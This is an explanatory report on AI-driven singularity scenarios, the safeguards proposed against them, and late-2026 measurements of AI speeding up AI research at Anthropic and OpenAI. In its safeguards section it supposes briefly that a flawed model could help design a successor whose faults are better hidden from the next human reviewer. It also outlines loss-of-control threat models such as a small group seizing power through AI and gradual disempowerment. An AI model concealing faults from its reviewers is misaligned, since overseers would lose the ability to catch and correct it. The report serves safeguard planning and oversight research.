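# Safeguards against different kinds of AI-driven singularity, and their limits

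## What an AI-driven singularity is, and the kinds that safeguards address

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes so fast, or so deeply, that people can no longer predict or control events. In most accounts, AI causes this by becoming good enough at research to improve itself, or good enough at everything else that those in charge no longer need human work or consent. A safeguard is any measure to prevent, slow or soften such a change. Safeguards may be technical, legal, economic or political. Examples include a cap on computer chips and an income scheme for people who lose their jobs.

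People use the word "singularity" for several different things. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity, though he saw it as a steep curve with no single tipping point. Whether he is right depends on which meaning he has in mind. The choice of safeguard also depends on the kind of singularity. For example, a limit on chips does little to protect citizens whose government no longer needs their taxes.

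### Three ideas behind one word

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history, by which he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress that keeps accelerating. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he added that it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

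Later writers call Good's machine a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. The loop can be partial, with people still doing much of the work, or fully automatic.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, accepted Good's idea of a runaway and asked what it would look like to the people left behind. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues that they could not know, because our models of the world stop working once minds greater than ours shape events, much as an animal has no model of human affairs. This limit is the prediction horizon, and Vinge noticed that science-fiction writers had already run into it, as "an opaque wall across the future". He also distinguished faster minds from qualitatively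 better ones. A human-like mind that runs a million times faster is superhuman in a weak sense, and people could in principle replay its reasoning slowly. He suggested that speed might not make up for a difference in quality, since a dog's mind at high speed might never arrive at a human insight. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought it might come from computer networks, brain–computer interfaces or biology as well as from AI.

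In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued from history that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the pace of change grows exponentially. He held that when one method runs out, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, engineers move to another and the trend continues. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He estimated that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) was more careful about such plots, and warned in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the person who draws the curve also chooses the data points.

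Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil thinks people can say meaningful things about life beyond the horizon, partly because they will have merged with the machines. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he defines the Singularity as that merger and still expects it around 2045. Neither he nor Hutter expects anything literally infinite, although that is what "singularity" means in mathematics. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent it, and Kurzweil calls his use of the term a metaphor.

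Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group that he helped to found, complained that people were mashing these ideas together. He gave each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
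| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than ours will make a future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about what follows |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | A technology that raises intelligence feeds back on itself | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability surges to superintelligence |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's chip trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the strong horizon claim and the strong explosion claim. Under the first, no such forecast is possible. Under the second, progress would have stopped following the old trend long before then.

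The conflict between these views affects how safeguards should be planned. If change follows a smooth curve, a legislature can phase in rules on a timetable. If an intelligence explosion is coming, the rules have to be in force before AI can drive its own improvement, and a timetable based on past trends will be too late. If people cannot predict what a superior intelligence will do, they should distrust any plan that depends on such predictions.

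Accounts of the singularity also differ on whose intelligence grows. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account, but also found that the name covers two quite different stories. Writers usually present the first, in which machines surpass people, as a danger, and the second, in which people enhance themselves, as a hope. Kurzweil's merger of people with machines mostly belongs to the second, while the safeguards discussed here are for the machines in the first.

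### Three feedback loops and the explosions they could drive

Good did not say which part of the machine would improve. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill divide the process into three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how a transition to advanced AI might go. The loops differ mainly in how long each cycle takes.

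In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the techniques developers apply after the main training run. The central case is an AI company whose systems do all of its research and engineering. The main delay is training a new leading model, which took about three months when the essay appeared. Fine-tuning and similar changes take much less time.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Each factory then makes better chips. This loop has a delay of many months, because manufacturers must fit the new technology into their factories and print a stock of chips before anyone can train AI on them.

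In the chip production loop, robots do all the work of making more chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. A new factory takes years to build.

The paper predicts that AI will take over these loops in the same order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect all the data they need by observing their own staff. Chip researchers work outside AI companies, learn much of their skill through apprenticeship, and must test ideas in physical experiments. Factory work needs advanced robots, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly compared with other branches of AI.

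Earlier feedback loops continue when later ones start, so there are three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software intelligence explosion needs only better algorithms and data. An AI-technology intelligence explosion also needs AI-driven progress in chip design, and a full-stack intelligence explosion needs AI-driven growth in chip production as well. Forethought estimates the chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation at roughly 50% for software alone, 75% with chip design added, and 90% for the full stack. It calls these numbers very rough, and they don't account for regulation or conflict.

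If the software loop fizzles, the danger has not passed. The authors find three sequences fairly plausible:

- **Gradual.** Software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress on their own. A full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and becomes extremely fast only later.
- **Bumpy.** A software explosion raises effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) about a thousandfold and stalls. Slower explosions through chips and factories follow.
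- **Rapid.** Software gains of a millionfold or more arrive within months and shorten the delays in chip design and factory building, so the later explosions begin before anyone notices a lull.

How well a safeguard works depends heavily on the kind of explosion. A halt to new chip factories could hold back a full-stack explosion for years, but a software explosion would run on chips that companies already own.

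The kind of explosion also affects how many parties could stop it. According to Forethought, the owners of existing chips and the best algorithms would control a software explosion. It would most likely happen in the United States, and power could end up with a single company. An AI-technology explosion would give some leverage to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have much of the chip industry. A full-stack explosion would also involve mining, construction and energy, which would give China and the Gulf states leverage too. More parties would then have some power to stop the process, but more of them would have to agree to stop it.

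The division into three is admittedly somewhat arbitrary. For instance, the same loop includes both new Nvidia designs, which can often go to print immediately, and new ASML machines, which must first be installed in a factory.

### Losing control in other ways

An economic singularity is the point at which AI does nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs until there was "true technological unemployment". Some economists instead use the term for runaway growth. For example, Hutter reports Robin Hanson's conjecture that the economy might come to double every month or even every week.

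A small group might also use AI to seize power. Rulers and plotters have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse their orders. AI systems that do those jobs would remove that check. A sudden lead in AI would make seizing power easier, and a software explosion might give one company or government such a lead.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. Institutions come to depend on AI instead of people as they make one sensible decision after another, and they lose their reasons to listen to people. Vinge credits the engineer Eric Drexler with an early version of this worry, that governments with tools as powerful as nanotechnology might decide they no longer need citizens.

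The table compares these with the explosions and the prediction horizon. Its entries on the speed and control of the explosions follow Forethought. Nobody has measured the speed of the other four, and their entries are rough judgements.

| Kind | What grows or is lost | How fast | Who loses control, and to whom | Where one could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software intelligence explosion | AI ability grows through algorithms and data | Months per turn, less for fine-tuning | Rivals and governments, to the owner of the most chips and best algorithms; everyone, if that owner cannot control its AI | Automated research, training runs, use of existing chips |
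| AI-technology intelligence explosion | AI ability grows through software and chip design | Many months per turn | As above, but chip-industry firms and their governments keep some leverage | Chip designers, toolmakers, the supply of new chips |
| Full-stack intelligence explosion | AI ability and industrial capacity both grow | Years per turn at first, perhaps far less later | Countries that build slowly, to those that build fast | Factories, power stations, mines, robots |
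| Economic singularity | People lose wages and bargaining power | Years, unevenly by occupation | Workers, to the owners of AI and other capital | Taxes, ownership, public income |
| Seizure of power | Checks on rulers disappear | Days to months once it starts | Citizens and institutions, to a small group | Who may command AI in armies, agencies and companies |
| Gradual disempowerment | People lose influence over institutions | Years to decades | Citizens, to institutions that run on AI | Voting, courts, public budgets, rules on delegation |
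| Prediction horizon | People lose foresight | As fast as the process behind it | Planners, to minds they cannot model | Starting conditions and reserves, before the horizon arrives |

Some researchers do not expect any kind of singularity. In a 2017 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, half called the intelligence explosion argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% called it likely or quite likely. The survey predates the present generation of AI systems, so it is weak evidence of current opinion, but the reasons for doubt remain. Returns to research may diminish, or intelligence may have an upper limit. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but denies that they would mark a break in history. Hutter thought the most likely obstacle, though not a very likely one,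 was that people might choose not to go ahead. Safeguards that slow or ban the work are meant to help people make that choice collectively.

### Five questions for judging a safeguard

1. **Which process does it act on?** A measure may work well against one kind of singularity and leave the others untouched.
2. **What triggers it?** The trigger may be a date, an event or a capability threshold, which is a stated level of AI ability or speed of progress that calls for a set response.
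3. **Who must act?** Somebody needs the authority, the knowledge and enough time.
4. **How can others check?** Rivals and the public need evidence that the people responsible did what they promised.
5. **What happens if it fails?** Some failures are visible and people can repair them. Others stay hidden and grow.

Take a simple rule: a human must approve each new AI model before anyone uses it.

The rule applies to the software loop, between one model and its successor, and does not address wages or the conduct of governments. It affects speed mainly by delaying each generation. Suppose the review takes two weeks. If the generation time (the time from one AI system to the successor it helps build) is three months, the review adds about 15%. If the generation time fell to one week, the same review would triple it, and the company would be under heavy pressure to cut the review short when it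 mattered most.

The trigger depends on what counts as "new". If only a full training run counts, developers can improve a model a good deal through fine-tuning without asking permission. The rule also has to cover models that a company uses only internally, since those models would do the research.

An employee whose bonus depends on the launch is a poor choice to approve it, and an outside official may lack the knowledge to decide. Either one may come to rely on AI-written summaries of what the model can do, and an AI would then be doing much of the approving.

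Outsiders cannot easily check that the signer understood the model, even though they can check the signature and date. A rival abroad may not even learn that the model exists.

If the reviewer refuses a safe model, the company loses time and perhaps its lead. Approving a flawed model is more dangerous because that model helps design its successor, and the next reviewer has to find a fault that is one generation older and may be better hidden.

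## Working out how fast an AI feedback loop could run

Anyone who sets a review period for new AI models needs some idea of how fast the self-improvement loop will run. Nobody has yet observed AI improving itself without human involvement, so the estimates combine an economic model of technological progress with data on how quickly software has improved.

### Why the loop might speed up or fizzle out

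Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe a simple version of the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the company needs two papers to learn how to run its AI on half the chips. After two months it can run two AI researchers on the same hardware. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18, the company's four researchers need four and a half months, so the loop is slowing down.

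Now suppose each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, at which point the company would in theory have infinitely many researchers. The loop speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than the work gets harder.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the usual equation for this to the economist Charles Jones:

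dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ measures how much adding labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If λ is 0.6, they get only about 1.5 times as much done, because they duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the workforce stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts its percentage growth rate by about a quarter.

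Once AI does all the research, the workforce depends on the software. Labour equals compute, C, multiplied by efficiency, A. Putting C · A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If the number of chips stays fixed, everything in front of the last term is a constant. Dividing both sides by A then gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. When they are equal, growth is exponential. When λ is less than β, AI keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls.

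Suppose A starts at 1 and the constant is 1 a year. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent on A is 1.2 and the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, where t is the time in years. A becomes infinite after 5 years, when the denominator reaches zero. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and A = (1 + 0.2t)^5, which never becomes infinite.

| Years elapsed | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
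| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 30.4 | 134 | 312,500,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

The three curves are close together after one year but far apart after four. Ord treats the blow-up date as a point by which some factor outside the model must be controlling growth.

Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while Eth and Davidson use it for the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, which in this model is λ divided by β. The two are easy to confuse because both have their tipping point at 1, but in the explosive example above Ord's r is 1.2 and Eth and Davidson's is 1.5. From here on, this report calls Ord's r the "growth exponent" and Eth and Davidson's r "research returns".

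The model also includes the number of AI workers but not how intelligent they are. Ord says it really describes a labour explosion, and that this is something of a lower bound because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### What changes when improvement comes in steps

The equation treats improvement as continuous. Ord objects that AI improves in steps, since a new system can't help build its successor until someone has designed it, trained it and put it to work. Each step adds a finite amount, however large, so no finite number of steps reaches infinity. If every step takes at least a day, then there is no singularity in the mathematical sense.

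A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If generations take a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one year. If they take a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though each generation is shorter than the last. Under Ord's singularity theorem, growth reaches a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability has no upper bound.

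The size of each improvement matters surprisingly little to whether a singularity occurs. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, even if each generation multiplies capability by an enormous and growing factor. A singularity does occur if the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability.

Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, computer speeds double every two years, and at some point AI takes over the research that makes them double. The first doubling after that takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes half a year. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so after 4 years the computers are infinitely fast.

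If each step takes at least three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install the new chips, there is no singularity at year 4. The first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, but every later one also takes 3 months. Even so, computer speed then doubles four times a year, which is 16-fold annual growth, compared with about 1.4-fold when people did the research. Computers are 32 times faster than at the start by year 4, and 512 times faster by year 5.

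Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips may take decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI can redesign its own scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools) in seconds, but scaffolding is a small part of what makes AI good at research, so the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. He finds it plausible that growth would first accelerate as AI shortened the generation time, then become a very fast exponential, and finally level off.

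Eth and Davidson had already considered whether long training runs would stop a software explosion. They argued that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. For example, if training becomes 30 times more efficient, the company can cut the next run to a third of the length and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a more powerful model. They concluded that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. Their argument holds as long as runs can keep getting shorter, but Ord expects runs to reach a fixed minimum length.

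Even without a true singularity, progress could be too fast for most safeguards. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the progress curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### How much progress might fit into a year

Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the pace in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast. They assume that the company gets no more chips after that, and that nobody pauses to check whether a new system is safe or to understand how it works. Their forecast therefore describes the pace without safeguards.

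They ran the growth model many times and drew four inputs at random from wide ranges:

| Input | Range | Median | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Surveys of AI researchers and simple growth models |
| Research returns | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | The history of image-recognition software, with adjustments |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates | 11 years | Comparisons with how efficiently people learn |
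| Gain in speed from doubling the AI workforce | 11% to 52% | 23% | Rough judgements about parallel work and the importance of labour |

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. For the same amounts of progress within four months, their estimates are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, from better software and more chips together, so three years is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

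The 60% figure depends heavily on the initial speed-up. They estimate that software has accounted for about half of recent progress, so software research that runs eight times faster delivers about four years of total progress per year. Three years of progress can therefore fit into one even if the loop never accelerates, as long as it doesn't slow down too soon. Fitting ten years into one is much harder, because the loop must keep accelerating and the limits of software must be far off.

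Davidson and Houlden largely accept the criticism that their inputs are guesses. They list "garbage in, garbage out" as a limitation and say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of research returns shows how much their numbers depend on judgement. The research group Epoch estimated that the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden doubled that figure to 2.8, because better training also makes AI more capable, and raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 and again to 1.7, because the supply of chips would no longer be growing, and subtracted another 0.5 because good ideas would have become scarcer by 2030. The result, 1.2, is above the tipping point, but by less than the size of several of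 those adjustments. Their median inputs imply a growth exponent of just 1.05.

The room for improvement is even harder to estimate. Estimates rest partly on guesses about how much faster a person could learn with better data and a better-designed brain.

The broad result is fairly stable, however. Allowing for the time needed to retrain each new model hardly changed the probabilities. In a version where AI took over research gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, though that version also used more optimistic inputs.

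### Whether chips and experiments would hold the loop back

AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. If a company had a million AI researchers and one data centre, most of them might spend their time waiting to use it. Software has improved quickly in the past, but the supply of compute was also growing quickly, and that growth may have caused much of the improvement.

Davidson and Houlden do allow for this. In their model, labour and compute contribute equally to research, so 900 times as much thinking makes progress only about 15 times faster. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds progress up by a factor of 2.8, since parallel work brings diminishing returns, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a further factor of 5.5. However, in their formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute. If some experiments have to run at full scale,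 extra researchers eventually add nothing, and the available compute determines how fast research goes.

Eth and Davidson offer several replies. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run begins and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Some work, such as improving prompts and scaffolding, needs little compute.

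Another argument, from Davidson and Houlden, is historical. Software kept improving as companies got more chips, but if the most useful experiments are as large as a leading training run, those chips did not let companies do more of them, because the leading runs grew as well.

These replies make a software explosion plausible, but they don't show that it would happen. Researchers may have found easy improvements each time they got access to a new scale of hardware, and those would stop with a fixed stock of chips. To account for this, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for research returns from 1–4 to 0.5–2. The new range includes values at which progress would fizzle out and values at which it would explode.

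The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam is much more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that ideas are getting harder to find, and that AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep up their present pace. His measure of strength may not match research returns exactly, but even Davidson and Houlden's lowest value, 0.4, would only have to be multiplied by two and a half to reach the tipping point. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

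The dispute over compute has already affected how people interpret the first measurements. In October 2026, an outside study estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, some sceptics objected that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster. But 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the study had ruled out extra compute as the cause.

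Another possible bottleneck is research judgement. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and extra credits for chips. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments on their own, but they were poor at choosing which ideas deserved the compute and at abandoning ones that failed. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results and rejected both, and neither agent used even half of its budget.

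The experiment included only two papers, so it provides little evidence about how common the problem is, but it does suggest that today's agents would not make good use of unlimited chips. The growth model assumes that AI does every part of the research. As long as people have to choose the projects, they limit how fast the feedback loop can run.

Some bottlenecks could also ease as AI grows the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss in a note for the research organisation METR, considers loops in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more chips and data. Several loops can combine to produce runaway feedback even if each is too weak to do so alone.

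For example, suppose software and the supply of chips each have a growth exponent of 0.8. Neither would explode on its own. But if each also speeds up the other with an exponent of 0.3, and they rise together from a level of 1, the exponents add up to 1.1. At the same rate as in the earlier example, both would explode after 10 years.

The paper's general test is whether the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix containing all these effects is greater than 1. This eigenvalue measures the combined strength of the loops, and with a single loop it equals the growth exponent. To apply the test, economists would need to estimate five more quantities: how much improvements in AI raise output, how much training compute and data each improve AI, and how much progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments and on compute for running AI researchers. Until they have those estimates, a weak software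 loop is not enough to rule out an explosion through the wider economy, though an explosion that depends on new factories would give people longer to respond.

### How much warning a safeguard would have

If Naam is right, rapid progress will keep requiring more chips, power and money. Governments could anticipate much of that demand from construction plans and company accounts, and would probably have years to respond.

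A fizzle could still be dangerous at the start. Eth and Davidson give an example in which software doubles in the first month after AI takes over all of the research, and research returns are 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. A safeguard would have to be ready on the first day, but the progress it had to keep up with would slow over time.

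If AI made three years of progress in one year, which Davidson and Houlden think more likely than not, institutions working at their ordinary pace would struggle to keep up. AI would make six months of progress while a company took two months to respond to a worrying test result, and three years of progress while a legislature took a year to pass a law.

With research returns of 3, there would be almost no time to respond. After a first doubling of one month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If nothing else intervened, growth in the model would become infinite after about 81 days, before a regulator who receives monthly reports had seen the third one. Any rule meant for this case has to be in force beforehand, with the response already agreed.

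Waiting for better data may not reveal which case is real. In the first table, the three curves had reached 2.5, 2.7 and 3.1 after a year, and real measurements of AI progress are much too noisy to tell them apart. Ord goes further and argues that no finite run of data can show whether growth will lead to a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because the answer depends on the whole future path of growth. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be alarming, but it would not prove that a singularity was coming.

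Ord therefore suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times. If a new generation can't take less than three months, inspectors have three months to examine each one, though the jump between generations may be very large. If there is no natural minimum, a speed limit could set a minimum time between one model and the next.

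## Detecting self-accelerating AI research in time

Ord wants companies to report generation times, which would give governments one useful measurement. But research can also speed up between one model and the next, as staff hand more of their work to the models they already have, so an early-warning system needs several measurements. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan and colleagues ask companies to report how much of their research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

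### What companies can measure, and what the numbers miss

GovAI cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This share depends on how the company divides research into tasks, and it is a poor guide to speed. An AI that does 90% of the tasks may leave the slowest 10% to people, which then limits the company's pace. Research can also speed up a lot while the share stays low, because people who work with AI get more done.

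OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Argentine news site Infobae, in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If staff learn which jobs suit the agents, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same.

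Another approach starts from the amount of code. METR (2026), in a note from July, took an eightfold rise in code output per contributor at Anthropic and worked out what it implied for research as a whole:

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

U is how much more a researcher gets done overall. M is the rise in code output, here 8, and g is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding. M and g can differ because researchers divide their time differently once coding gets cheaper. β is the weight of coding in the job, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other research work. Nobody knows σ, but it turns out to matter very little. Suppose coding was half the job:

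| σ | Speed-up in coding (g) | Overall gain (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

The overall gain barely changes with σ because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), where σ roughly cancels out. Coding's share of the job matters much more. If coding were only a quarter of the job, the gain would fall to about 1.7. The calculation also assumes that every extra line of code is worth as much as the earlier ones.

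Experiments still need chips, so in Davidson and Houlden's growth model, making each researcher 2.8 times as productive would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 1.7.

Asking staff is easier but less reliable. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic's employees have given much higher figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises one of the company's earlier surveys and asks the company to disclose the exact question and how long people spent answering. By October, informal polls at Anthropic had reached a factor of 12. Staff could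 report such a figure honestly even if the company's work as a whole had sped up much less. If half of a project is coding and half is waiting for experiments, making the coding 12 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster.

Spending is easier to count. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Spending on agents would probably rise early in a runaway process, because agents would be doing the work. But spending shows how much work they attempt, not how much of it is good. The causes of an increase in research activity are also hard to separate. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but researchers had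 gained both better agents and more chips.

Decisions are the hardest to measure. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August. The researchers who worked on pretraining (the main training run) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, credited people with every central idea. But Infobae reports that one researcher on GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed on 18 November, credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another said that their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are only recollections, but a company that recorded only who approved each decision would have missed the change.

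### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to combine such measurements is METR's study of Anthropic, mentioned earlier. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the study at length and reproduces a summary of what METR saw. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, the history of its algorithmic improvements, staff numbers, spending on agents, internal surveys and documents about work that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the agreed scope left out particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

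METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central result that the score had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR also considered the other evidence and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

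METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and estimated, with wide uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). By that estimate, if the rate of progress has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

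Most of the gain came from AI assisting people. An agency report in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), quotes METR's understanding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no convincing evidence that algorithms, compute or data would become a bottleneck within 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding and had changed its view several times during the study. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

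Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 (the technical report that accompanies a model) had put it at 1.7 times, and METR reached 1.9 by including models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still have made a case for a single jump, with no change in the underlying rate. The Indian Express gives the completion dates of three unreleased models as July, August–September and September–October. These dates are only a month or two apart, but the public can't infer the generation time from them without knowing how much each model helped to build the next.

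### The case against the estimate

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

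Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that redacting them made METR's work harder to check. METR's staff saw the redacted evidence, so their estimate rests on more than the public version contains, but outside experts cannot check the missing part for mistakes.

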